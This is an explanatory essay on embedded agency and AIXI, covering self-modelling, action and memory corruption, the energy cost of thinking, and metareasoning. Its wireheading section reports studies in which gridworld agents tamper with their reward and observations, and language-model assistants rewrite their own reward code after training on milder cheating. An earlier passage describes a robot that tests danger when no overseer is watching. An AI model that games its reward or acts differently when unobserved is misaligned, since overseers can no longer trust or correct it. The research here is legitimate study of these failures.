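The dispute is about whether AIXI would have any reason, before the anvil fell, to expect zero reward afterward. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that it might not. A person who sees others die concludes that the same could happen to them, because they think of themselves as one mind among many. AIXI can't draw this conclusion, since no world in its hypothesis class contains AIXI. Bensinger suggests that it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had learned that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

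Newer versions of AIXI's formula can represent something like death. Some candidate programs run forever without printing another percept, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.9, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward. Death is therefore the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0. The paper also proves that, in the second case, an agent that knows its environment will seek death.

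Bensinger doubts that AIXI would ever strongly expect to die, because for any program that reproduces the past and then signals death, a shorter one reproduces the past and carries on. Similarly, if your toaster burned you in several strange ways this morning, you wouldn't conclude that using it again would end the universe. Defenders of AIXI reply that a program that stops producing percepts could sometimes be the most plausible explanation of the evidence.

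### The Precommitment game

Nate Soares, another researcher at the institute, devised a game where the failure is certain to happen. It is set in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that carry their own computers and can inspect one another's.

The grid has two cells and the game lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100 and shields that Rob cannot break in time. The player writes Rob's program and scores the value of everything held by robots in the left cell at the end of step 5.

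Omega will drop its \$100 in step 3 if Rob has committed itself to dropping its \$1 in the same step. Omega can't simulate Rob's computer, so it looks only at the first eight memory registers. Registers 0, 1 and 2 hold Rob's current program, its input and its output. Omega requires the other five to contain the following:

- register 3 is empty;
- register 4 holds the command to drop the cargo;
- register 5 holds a loop that waits for the next step and then runs register 6;
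- register 6 copies the command from register 4 into the output and then runs register 7;
- register 7 holds another waiting loop, after which Rob may run any program.

To win, Rob must move right in step 1, arrange its registers in step 2, drop its \$1 in step 3, pick up the \$100 in step 4 and return home in step 5. Soares wrote a short fixed program that does this and scores \$100.

AIXItl never gets the \$100, even if Rob's computer is enormous and the game repeats forever without erasing Rob's memory. AIXItl chooses only what goes into the output register. The other registers hold AIXItl itself, and none of its available actions rewrites them. It could move right, drop its cargo at the right moment and try to pick up Omega's, but Omega would see the wrong program and keep the \$100. AIXI would fail in the same way in a universe where it could run. Soares concludes that Rob's source code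 is an output that AIXItl doesn't control.

One objection is that the game is unfair because Omega rewards a particular kind of program. Soares replies that Rob can read Omega's code, which is simple, so an intelligent agent should be able to work out which kind of program it rewards. He also describes a Heating Up game, in which the other player reacts to the heat of Rob's computer and never reads its code.

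Another objection is that AIXItl fails because its output doesn't go to all of Rob's registers. If it did, AIXItl could write the program that Omega requires. But the machine would then stop being AIXItl after its first action, and Hutter's guarantees would no longer apply to it. It would also probably overwrite itself with something useless while it was still learning the rules.

One critic proposed a workaround in which Rob saves a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl has written, and then restores the backup. AIXItl treats each program as a single action. This could satisfy Omega, which checks only the first eight registers, so AIXItl's inability to rewrite its own code depends partly on how an engineer connects it. The critic conceded that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die or have any control over the backup. The engineer would also have to know beforehand that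 self-modification would matter.

### Could AIXI learn to avoid damage?

Hutter has argued that AIXI would not drop the anvil. People believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies, and this rarely led them to destroy themselves. AIXI could watch its own arms through a camera and learn how its body works, much as a child does.

Engineers could also give the robot a form of pain by lowering its reward whenever something threatened its hardware. It could then learn to avoid those situations long before it knew what the signals meant. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies, so human caution may depend less on a correct theory of the self than Bensinger supposes. Engineers could also keep the robot away from danger, as parents keep small children away from cliffs.

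Bensinger raises three difficulties for this kind of training when a human gives the punishments:

- The robot learns to predict when its trainers will punish it, so it has no reason to fear a danger that they don't recognise.
- A series of small punishments near a cliff doesn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To prevent the jump, the robot would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn.
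- The robot may notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

Automatic pain sensors would avoid the last problem but not the other two. A robot that rescues climbers also has to work near cliffs, so its trainers can't simply punish it for approaching a cliff.

Safe experiments are a better answer. In Bensinger's dialogue, the character who defends AIXI suggests holding a magnet near one of AIXI's fuses so that it sees its right arm slow down. After many such tests, it would have an accurate model of how changes to its hardware affect it. Another defender imagined an agent that runs on several machines in different places. Each time it lost a machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and could extrapolate to losing them all.

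Soares accepts that AIXItl could notice a correlation between the contents of its memory chips and its own calculations. But he says it would not pay even a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering those chips, because its formula assumes the calculation will continue correctly. One critic replied that AIXI considers worlds that, after a certain moment, respond to some other program instead of its actions. Such a world is a fair model of being replaced, but AIXI would have to give this model a high probability before the first replacement, when it had no evidence for it.

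The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Bensinger grants that AIXI could model its hardware accurately and that a well-trained dualistic agent might never destroy itself. Soares grants that a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful, and that no agent inside the universe could model it perfectly. Their critics grant that AIXI cannot represent its own choices as the product of a computer in the world, and that it would need careful guidance until it knew enough to protect itself. Both sides also agree that every learning agent can fall into a trap it cannot foresee.

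Researchers still dispute how far AIXI would generalise from non-fatal damage to fatal damage. For years the arguments were informal, and nobody proved whether AIXI would drop the anvil. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter set out to formalise these commonly asserted failures, concentrating on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. The critics have the better case for dangers that resemble the training. The Precommitment game is harder for them to answer, because no action available to AIXItl would help, whatever it learns.

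### The robot in the radioactive room

Damage can cause trouble even when it doesn't destroy the agent. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, who also works on AIXI theory. A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear disaster, and the radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave.

Suppose the robot can lift drums of waste in a radioactive room or sweep a clean corridor. Lifting a drum earns 10 points, letting go of it earns nothing, and sweeping earns 6. In the radioactive room, half the time the robot decides to lift a drum, it lets go instead. Deciding to lift therefore earns 5 points on average, so the robot should stay in the corridor.

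An ordinary AIXI would keep going back. After 20 visits, its history might contain ten entries where it lifted a drum and earned 10 points, and ten where it let go and earned nothing. It correctly infers that lifting is worth 10 points and letting go is worth nothing, so it plans to lift the next drum and expects 10 points. Half of its past actions were bad, but the formula doesn't use this to predict what it will do next. As Wyeth puts it, AIXI plans its decisions and does not predict them. The formula inserts the best action for each future step, so AIXI treats its past mistakes as though someone else had made them.

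Wyeth describes this kind of action corruption with a function $f$. If the agent selects action $a$, then $f(a'\mid a)$ is the probability that it actually performs $a'$. (In general $f$ can also depend on everything that has happened so far.) Let $\mu(e\,\|\,a')$ be the probability that the environment returns percept $e$ after the agent performs $a'$. For one step, the probability of $e$ after the agent selects $a$ is

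$$\mu_f(e\,\|\,a)=\sum_{a'}f(a'\mid a)\,\mu(e\,\|\,a').$$

For a reward of 10 after the robot selects "lift", this gives $\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=\tfrac12$. In the new environment $\mu_f$, the radiation is one of the rules of the world. If $f$ is computable, AIXI can learn $\mu_f$ like any other environment, provided that its history records the actions it selected instead of the ones it performed.

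Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened AIXI" reconstructs those selections. It keeps its percepts but ignores the recorded actions. At each step it works out what AIXI's policy $\pi$ would have chosen from the beginning:

$$a^*_1=\pi(\text{empty history}),\qquad a^*_2=\pi(a^*_1e_1),\qquad a^*_3=\pi(a^*_1e_1a^*_2e_2),$$

and so on up to the present. It then chooses its next action as though this were its true history. In the radioactive room, the reconstructed history contains 20 decisions to lift, ten of which earned 10 points and ten of which earned nothing. The robot now expects 5 points from another attempt, and goes to sweep the corridor.

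Wyeth proved that this works in general for computable corruption. A hardened AIXI whose actions are subject to $f$ receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI that acts without interference in $\mu_f$. This also gives a partial answer to the anvil problem. If engineers tamper harmlessly with the robot's computer before giving the robot powerful arms, it can learn that physical changes to the computer change what its body does. The simplest extension of that rule is that crushing the computer would permanently disrupt the robot's actions.

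The repair requires the robot to repeat its earlier reasoning exactly. A real machine can only approximate AIXI's choices, and the approximation improves with more computing power. After an upgrade, it might compare its old decisions with its new calculations and mistake ordinary past errors for corruption. Wyeth suspects that some such agents would conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces corruption, but has not been able to prove it. Repeating earlier reasoning also takes time: after 1,000 steps, the agent must reconstruct about 1,000 decisions before it can make the next one.

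Hardened AIXI also assumes that its percepts are intact and that the reconstruction itself runs correctly. Radiation that reaches the memory or the program would break both assumptions. And the agent learns about its physical nature only from interference that it has experienced. Wyeth doubts that it could reach the same conclusion just by noticing that computers exist. (In a later design, self-reflective AIXI, the agent predicts its own actions and handles most corruption without this patch.)

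### Corrupted memory

An agent might compare its memory with its own policy to check whether something has altered the memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) examines how far this can work for an agent with unlimited computing power, assuming that the environment can rewrite the agent's memory but not its program.

Suppose a robot always turns left when it sees a red light. If its memory contains a red light followed by a right turn, the memory must be false. But if someone edited both the light and the turn in its memory, so that it shows a green light and the turn the robot would have made at a green light, the robot can't detect the change this way.

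Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can keep altering an agent's memory indefinitely without leaving a contradiction. For example, it can let the agent act normally for ten steps, then delete the last five from its memory and change the last remaining observation. It never has to invent an action, because the agent really chose every action still in memory in response to what came before. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500, and the environment has altered its memory about 100 times.

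A reliable clock would let an agent detect missing steps, but not every false history. Orseau and Ring argue that agents which maximise reward, or the accuracy of their predictions, eventually behave predictably in some environments. An environment that can predict such an agent can write a false history of the right length, including the actions the agent would have taken. They argue that an agent which seeks only knowledge is harder to deceive, because its actions never become fully predictable. With a reliable clock, it could be fooled only a finite number of times.

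Hardened AIXI uses the same comparison, but it assumes its percepts are accurate and concludes from a mismatch that something interfered with its actions, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent concludes that something altered its memory. A robot exposed to both kinds of fault could not tell from the mismatch alone which had occurred. Orseau and Ring note that if the environment can also change the agent's program, the agent may really have taken an action that its present program would never choose.

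Memory loss can also make random behaviour better than any fixed rule. For example, suppose a machine with two buttons resets the agent's memory to the same state after each press. The machine records which button the agent presses in step 2, and from then on rewards only the other one. A deterministic agent always has the same memory when it chooses, so it keeps pressing the same button and earns nothing. An agent that tosses a coin earns the reward about half the time.

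An agent that knows about this danger has to consider every past that could have produced its present memory. Those pasts depend on what it would have done in them, which depends on how it would have interpreted its memory at the time. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, but they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign the probabilities.

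Real machines have an easier task if they can protect even part of their memory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers it more realistic to assume a small secure memory and a larger vulnerable one. The secure part could hold a short fingerprint of each file, which would change if almost anything in the file changed. This would detect tampering but would not restore what was lost, and it would fail if someone reached the secure part as well.

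Some agents store memories in the outside world without having been designed to. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a test for this in a simple grid. An agent that can see only one tile around itself has to remember something until the end of its route, and the experimenter moves it partway along. If it returns to its earlier course, it has an internal memory. If it carries on from its new position, it was using its position as the memory, so moving it was enough to make it forget. The paper warns that such agents can be fragile, or even fail catastrophically.

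Relying on the environment can also help an agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning agents of several sizes, trained with several algorithms, unintentionally used features of their environment as external memory. A designer who listed only the agents' internal memory would have missed part of what they relied on.

Deliberate external memory creates a different risk, because an agent that can write to its own records can also falsify them. *Episodic Memory in AI Agents Poses Risks that Should Be Studied and Mitigated* (2025) proposes letting users read, add and delete an AI agent's memories, but not letting the agent edit them.

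### Tampering with one's own inputs

Because AIXI's formula separates the agent from its environment, AIXI can't represent damage to its own reasoning, but it can represent interference with its inputs. Its hypothesis class includes programs in which some action leads to a stream of maximum rewards. A robot that sees no reason to protect its processor could therefore still try to attach a battery to its reward wire. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could stimulate the reward centres of their brains through electrodes.

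Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent freely rewrite its own inputs. They considered agents that pursue reward, a fixed goal, accurate prediction or knowledge. With the box, every agent except the knowledge-seeking one failed to do what it was designed for. A prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its inputs perfectly predictable, but a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do so because it would learn nothing from inputs it can already predict.

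*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested such behaviour in small simulations. It started with a dualistic agent and moved some of its parts into the environment, where the agent's actions could affect them. The simulations used AIXIjs, which runs approximations of AIXI in grids, here between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Walking onto a dispenser usually earned a high reward, moving carried a small penalty, bumping into a wall carried a larger one, and one blue tile altered the agent itself.

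In different versions, stepping on the blue tile did one of four things:

- it replaced the reward signal with the largest whole number the software could safely handle, around $10^{16}$;
- it changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum;
- it replaced the agent's observations, so that it seemed to be surrounded by dispensers;
- it changed the process that produced the observations, with the same result.

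Agents that planned only a few steps ahead sometimes missed the opportunity. When the researchers made them plan far enough ahead, the agents consistently went to the blue tile.

The analysis also predicts that an agent has no reason to falsify its observations unless its reward depends on them. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by blocking its own view.

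Rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room would remove its incentive to close its eyes, since doing so gives it no reason to believe that the dirt has gone. But its beliefs are stored in its memory, and a robot able to edit that memory could write in whichever belief earns the most reward. Majha and colleagues discussed this possibility without testing it. Their experiments also made the task easier by giving the agents the layout of the grid from the start, except for the location of the dispenser. They confirmed that a planner will tamper when doing so increases its reward, but they didn't show that an agent would discover an opportunity that nobody had placed there.

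Later work found similar behaviour in language models. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained AI assistants on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, beginning with flattery. In a small proportion of trials, the assistants then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which none of the earlier tasks had involved. Further training against the milder forms of cheating made this rarer but did not eliminate it. The gridworld agents tampered because an explicit calculation favoured the blue tile, whereas the language models appear to have generalised from milder cheating that had earned them rewards.

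## How thinking drains the agent's own battery

A computer uses electricity and gives off heat whenever it runs. On a mobile robot, the electricity comes from the same battery that turns the wheels, so thinking leaves the robot less energy to move. A dualistic agent leaves this effect out of its plans.

### A robot that plans for too long

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A delivery robot has a battery that holds 100 watt-hours (Wh) and a processor that draws 50 watts. Its next errand, including the return trip to the charger, will use 50 Wh. If the robot thinks for $t$ hours before it leaves, the battery will then hold $100-50t$ watt-hours. The robot needs at least 50 of them to get home, so

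$$100-50t\ge 50,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad t\le 1.$$

If it thinks for more than an hour, it will stop somewhere on the road. After two hours it can't leave at all.

A robot has to decide which of 60 parcels to carry. It can take or leave each one, so there are $2^{60}$ possible loads, or about $1.15\times10^{18}$. It checks them one at a time, at a billion per second, and won't leave until it has found the best. The full search would take about 36 years, but the battery runs out after two hours, when the robot has checked about one load in 160,000.

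The robot gets into trouble with far fewer than 60 parcels, because each extra parcel doubles the length of the search:

| Parcels | Time for the search | Energy for the search | Charge left for the errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | 15 Wh | 85 Wh |
| 41 | 37 minutes | 31 Wh | 69 Wh |
| 42 | 73 minutes | 61 Wh | 39 Wh |
| 43 | 147 minutes | 122 Wh | None; the search never ends |

The robot can take at most 41 parcels and still get home, with 19 Wh to spare. A processor twice as fast that drew the same power would allow only one more parcel.

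The robot doesn't foresee this because, like AIXI, it treats thinking as instantaneous. It evaluates every load as though it were about to leave with a full battery, so it calculates that it has 50 Wh to spare throughout the search, even as the battery dies.

Theoretical work on AI safety often makes the same simplification. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) studies an ideal agent that always takes the action an exhaustive search would find. The agent's reward function is part of the modelled universe, so it has a reason to protect that function from tampering. But Holtman notes that other parts of the agent's computing machinery remain outside that universe. The agent might therefore spend resources on protecting its reward function, but it would have no reason to save power by searching less. Holtman adds that a designer could include more of the machinery in the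 modelled universe.

### What the robot is missing

The robot's design could have any of three gaps:

- its percepts don't include a battery reading;
- none of its hypotheses links its own computing to the loss of charge;
- none of its actions makes it compute less.

The gaps need different repairs, and a robot with only one of them repaired can still strand itself.

A charge sensor supplies the missing reading. If somebody forgot to plug the robot in and it starts the day with 40 Wh, it can detect the low charge and stay at home. But a dualistic agent receives percepts only between actions. If the robot reads 100 Wh and begins a 36-year search for its next action, it won't receive another reading until it has finished searching and acted.

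The readings can also mislead the robot when it finishes in time. Suppose it reads 100 Wh, spends 37 minutes choosing among 41 parcels, and then uses 10 Wh driving to its first customer. The sensor now shows about 60 Wh, because choosing used about 30 Wh. The robot's history records only the drive between these readings, so it may conclude that the drive used all 40 Wh. If it then spends longer looking for shorter routes, it will lose even more charge.

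To avoid this mistake, the robot needs a hypothesis that links computing to power. Its past runs can provide the evidence, as long as it also reads the sensor just before it leaves. After errands with 38, 39 and 40 parcels, its records would show that the battery lost about 4, 8 and 15 Wh before the wheels turned. From these it could predict that computing for 42 parcels would use about 61 Wh, and refuse the order.

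The robot doesn't need a full simulation of its own reasoning to learn this. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that can't include such a simulation in its world-model. The agent considers only worlds that run for at most $t$ computation steps per turn. Running through all these worlds takes the agent itself more than $t$ steps, so any world that contains it exceeds the limit, and it gives zero probability to its own existence. But the agent can still learn a rule such as "each extra parcel doubles the loss", because the rule takes almost no time to compute.

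A robot can't always learn from experience how much charge its thinking uses. If its first order has 60 parcels, it has no earlier trips to learn from. And if it does the same amount of computing before every trip, it will see the same loss every time and can't tell whether the computing or a leaky battery caused it.

The robot might also learn that the computer in its chest draws 50 watts, but not that this computer makes its choices. Switching the computer off would then look like a good way to save power for the wheels. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the related prediction that an agent that plans with a learned model of the world would be mostly indifferent to what happens to the atoms between its computer's input and output registers.

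A robot that accounts for the energy it uses to think still needs a way to think less. An engineer could divide the search into one-minute blocks, each using about 0.8 Wh. After each block, the robot would get a new battery reading and choose whether to continue or to leave with the best load so far. Continuing and stopping would then be ordinary actions, and the robot could weigh the chance of a better load against a lower charge.

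A robot with a stop action still needs a way to decide when to use it, which is the subject of a separate theory called metareasoning. That decision also takes computing. A rough one-second check adds less than 2% to each block, but if the robot decided as AIXI would, by working through every possible future, it could empty the battery before deciding.

Stopping a search early also helps only if the partial result is useful. A robot choosing what to carry can stop after checking a thousandth of the possible loads and take the best one it has found, but a robot trying every combination of a lock usually has nothing until it finds the right one.

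### Cutoffs from outside

The engineer could instead add a separate circuit that ends the search when the charge falls to 50 Wh. This works even if the planning program has no battery reading or stop action and does not model thinking as using power. Robot vacuum cleaners use a simple version of this when they return to their chargers because their batteries are low.

A cutoff can still leave the robot with a poor plan, because the program searches as though it had time to finish. Suppose it numbers the parcels from 1 to 60 and checks loads in binary counting order, trying every combination of parcels 1 and 2, then every combination of parcels 1 to 3, and so on. After an hour it has checked 3.6 trillion loads, which is fewer than $2^{42}$, so it has not tried any load that contains any of the last 18 parcels. A program that took the cutoff into account would have spent the hour on loads drawn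 from all 60 parcels.

Somebody also has to choose the cutoff in advance. A reserve of 50 Wh is enough only if the errand takes no more energy than estimated, and a cold day or a steep detour would make it too small. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) compares choices like this with bridge building, where an engineer might divide the strength of the steel by a safety factor of 3. For the delivery robot, a factor of 1.5 would reserve 75 Wh and leave half an hour for thinking, while a factor of 2 would reserve the whole battery and leave no time. Holtman argues that calculation alone can't settle how large the factor should be, and that engineers rely on rules their profession has built up over time.

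The safety proofs in the same paper describe a mathematical agent, and a physical agent no longer matches that description once its processor loses power. Holtman recommends emergency power supplies for the processor and for the sensors and motors that matter most for safety, with enough energy to complete a safe shutdown. The delivery robot would still be stranded, but it could pull over instead of stopping in the middle of a crossing.

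Another approach is to change the agent's goals. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* examines what would happen if those goals gave the agent a strong incentive to limit the physical process that does its optimising. The aim is to reduce harm as well as save power, since an agent with badly specified goals may do less harm if it pursues them less forcefully.

This incentive would have no effect on the delivery robot unless the robot could affect its own computing and knew that it could. The robot might also satisfy the incentive by sending the search over the radio to a computer elsewhere. If the penalty for an empty battery were huge, the robot might never leave its charger. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* warns of a similar problem with penalties for intruding on the space around an agent's computer, where a huge penalty would make a capable agent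 devote all its resources to avoiding it.

### The Heating Up game

Soares uses heat to make a more general point about theories that separate an agent from its environment. In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. The box's designer meant each agent to have only one, and action $P$ takes one prize. Action $X$ cracks the box open and takes all ten, but to carry it out the agent has to reverse a hash. (A hash is a calculation that scrambles data into a short code. It is easy to perform and very hard to undo, and the usual method is to try one input after another.) The box also contains a thermometer. If it detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys itself and all the prizes. The rewards are therefore

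$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent gets too hot}\\ 1 & \text{if it stays cool and takes action } P\\ 10 & \text{if it stays cool and takes action } X\end{cases}$$

Suppose that reversing the hash takes 18 minutes of computing, and that the box destroys itself if the agent computes for five minutes without a break. An agent that works straight through gets nothing, and one that takes $P$ immediately gets one prize. An agent that works in five short bursts, cooling down after each, gets all ten. Soares leaves open whether a clever agent could find $X$ without overheating, since this depends on its hardware and environment.

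The game is a problem for a well-known measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In Soares's notation, an agent $A$ gets the score

$$LH(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A).$$

Here $M$ ranges over computable environments, $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of $M$'s description in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that $A$ collects in $M$. An agent scores well if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count for more. AIXI is the ideal agent by this measure.

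In this formula, an agent is only a rule that turns observations into actions. Two agents might both take action $X$ at the same moment, one after computing it for 18 minutes and the other because its programmer had built in the answer. Every environment $M$ responds to them in the same way, because it receives only their actions, so they must have the same $R_M$. But in the Heating Up game, the agent that computed its answer is hot and gets nothing, while the other is cool and gets ten prizes. The game therefore isn't any of the environments in the sum, and a high score is no evidence that an agent would play it well.

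A designer could add heat to the list of outputs, so that taking $X$ while hot and taking $X$ while cool would count as different actions. Soares accepts that an agent with a high score might then succeed, but thinks that AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it can't consider limiting its computation for a few steps.

AIXItl's design supports this, because it runs all its remaining candidate policies in every cycle, whether it ends up taking $P$ or $X$. If this work produces too much heat, AIXItl loses even the single prize that a much simpler agent could have taken. If it doesn't, AIXItl is safe only because the box happens to tolerate its usual temperature.

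### Wyeth's reply

Wyeth thinks the Heating Up game is not a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn what accompanies them in the environment, including heat. For instance, an agent could have a thermometer as an input and be able to choose between searching for a minute and resting for a minute. After some harmless practice, it would know that searching raises the temperature reading and resting lowers it, and it could plan its searches accordingly.

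Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair to an approximation that doesn't control its own computing, but argues that, with experience of similar situations, it could still predict that it would heat up. That prediction may be useful even without a stop action. The delivery robot could use it to turn down orders with more than 41 parcels, and an agent that knew it always ran hot could avoid boxes with thermometers.

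Wyeth and Soares are largely describing different machines. Soares is right about AIXItl as Hutter defined it, which has no action that reduces its computing. Wyeth's view holds for an approximation if an engineer has given it such actions and it gets some harmless practice first.

Wyeth also says that the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the approximation of AIXI. If the boundary encloses the robot's whole computer, heat is a side channel. If it encloses only a small planning program that sends jobs to a separate processor, each job is an action and the heat is one of its ordinary results. The planning program also uses power, though, and nothing accounts for that. This may not matter much. If the planner draws 1 watt and the processor 50, the planner uses 2 Wh in two hours, or 2% of the battery.

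AIXI's own theory has no ideal version of this arrangement. Wyeth tried to imagine an AIXI sending a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited resources, but decided that an agent with AIXI's computing power was too strong for this to be interesting. AIXI never needs to ration its thinking or use a calculator. The reply to Soares therefore depends on how a particular approximation works, and proofs about AIXI can't show that the approximation will manage its resources well.

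In Orseau and Ring's framework, the environment carries out all of an agent's computing, so the energy this uses is already included. A program that starts a 36-year search counts as one that makes the robot sit still until its battery is empty. A designer can compare it with other programs by what they achieve, but the framework doesn't explain how to find a good one.

### When overheating changes the decision

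Wyeth proposes a harder version of the game, in which the heat affects the agent's hardware and makes it take actions it did not intend. This is action corruption caused by the agent's own thinking.

Suppose a careful plan is worth a little more than a quick one, but takes so long that the processor overheats and the robot bungles half its attempts. Wyeth argues that AIXI would not learn to predict these failures, for the same reason it would keep going back to the radioactive room. A thermometer wouldn't change this, because the robot could see that its bungled actions had all come at high temperatures and still plan to act properly the next time it was hot.

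Overheating is harder to escape than a radioactive room, because the robot takes its processor wherever it goes. It is also harder to repair. Hardened AIXI has to reconstruct its earlier decisions, and on a real machine this repeated reasoning would produce more heat and run on the same processor whose errors it was supposed to detect.

The robot could avoid the repetition by recording each decision on a separate, cooler chip before sending the command to its motors. The record would reveal a fault between the decision and the motors. But if the heat had already changed the decision, the chip would store the wrong choice as if it were the intended one.

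## Deciding how much to think

Metareasoning treats each computation as an action. A minute of planning, like a minute of driving, uses resources and may bring a benefit, so a robot can compare planning with the alternatives, including acting immediately.

### The value of a computation

The benefit of thinking is that it may lead to a better choice. The value of a computation is therefore the expected gain from that better choice, minus the cost of the time and energy the computation uses. Let $\mu_a$ be the agent's present estimate of what action $a$ is worth, and $\mu'_a$ its estimate after it has run computation $c$. If the agent will act as soon as $c$ ends, the value of $c$ is

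$$V(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mu'_a\big]-\max_a \mu_a-\text{cost}(c).$$

For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a river by bridge or by ferry. The bridge is worth 6 points. The ferry is worth 8 if its timetable fits the robot's route and 2 if it doesn't. The robot considers these equally likely, so it values the ferry at 5. If it acts now, it takes the bridge and gets 6. If it works through the timetable first, it can take the ferry in the good case and the bridge in the bad one, for an average of 7. Working through the timetable takes three minutes, and the robot loses 0.2 points per minute, so the value of the computation is $7-6-0.6=0.4$.

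If the ferry were worth at most 5.5 points, the robot would take the bridge whatever it found in the timetable. The computation would then have a value of −0.6, even though the robot would learn just as much from it.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to two papers from 1968. James Matheson borrowed it from the theory of how much information is worth, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs. Good also distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from Type II, which accounts for them.

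Thinking longer can have much more serious consequences than losing a few points. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, any delay raises her risk of cardiac arrest. If they aren't, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program's estimate of the probability of respiratory failure improves the longer it runs.

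Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever this probability is above 40%. If the estimate is 90%, and further calculation could move it by at most 20 percentage points, the program should recommend the ventilator immediately. If the estimate is 45%, more calculation could change the recommendation, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. Horvitz and colleagues also define the value of perfect computation, which is the expected gain from having the finished answer at once. No partial calculation can gain more than this on average, so if this gain is smaller than the harm from even a short delay, the program should stop calculating.

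Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed these ideas into a general method for controlling search. The ideal rule in their 1991 book, as summarised in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), is to keep running whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then take the action that looks best. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program that uses the method to play the board game Othello. It easily beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves which can't affect the choice. Both programs judged positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer.

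Their program valued each computation as if it would be the last before the move. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption is not always true. Hay and colleagues explain that it tends to make a program stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change which move looks best.

A game with two possible moves shows why. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the program can simulate games to find out which. After one simulated win, it estimates that B wins 56% of the time. Another win would raise the estimate to 60%, and a loss would lower it to 50%, level with A. Neither result would give the program a reason to switch to A, so a single extra simulation would not improve its choice. Several simulations could, because two losses in a row would make A the better move. If the program continues until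 B's wins and losses differ by two, its expected chance of winning rises from 0.556 to 0.578, after an average of 2.6 more simulations. If the time spent on each simulation reduces the chance of winning by 0.005, the program gains 0.022 and loses 0.013.

The simulated wins and losses in this example could keep evening out, so there is no fixed number of simulations after which the best policy always stops. On an unlucky run, the penalties for computing may even add up to more than the decision is worth. But Hay and colleagues prove that, on average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. If perfect information would be worth 2 points and each computation subtracts 0.1, the average is at most 20.

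### A stopping problem

Often an agent has only one kind of computation and has to choose how long to continue it. Suppose that after $t$ minutes of planning, a robot's plan is worth

$$Q(t)=10\,(1-e^{-t/10})$$

points, and that each minute costs 0.2 points in delay and electricity. The plan improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and its worth approaches 10 without reaching it. The net value is

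$$N(t)=10\,(1-e^{-t/10})-0.2\,t.$$

The robot should continue as long as planning improves the plan faster than it adds to the cost. The rate of improvement is $e^{-t/10}$ points per minute, so the best time to stop is when

$$e^{-t/10}=0.2,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad t=10\ln 5\approx 16.1 .$$

By then the plan is worth 8 points and the robot has spent 3.2, leaving about 4.8.

| Minutes of planning | Worth of the plan | Cost | Net value |
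|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 16.1 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

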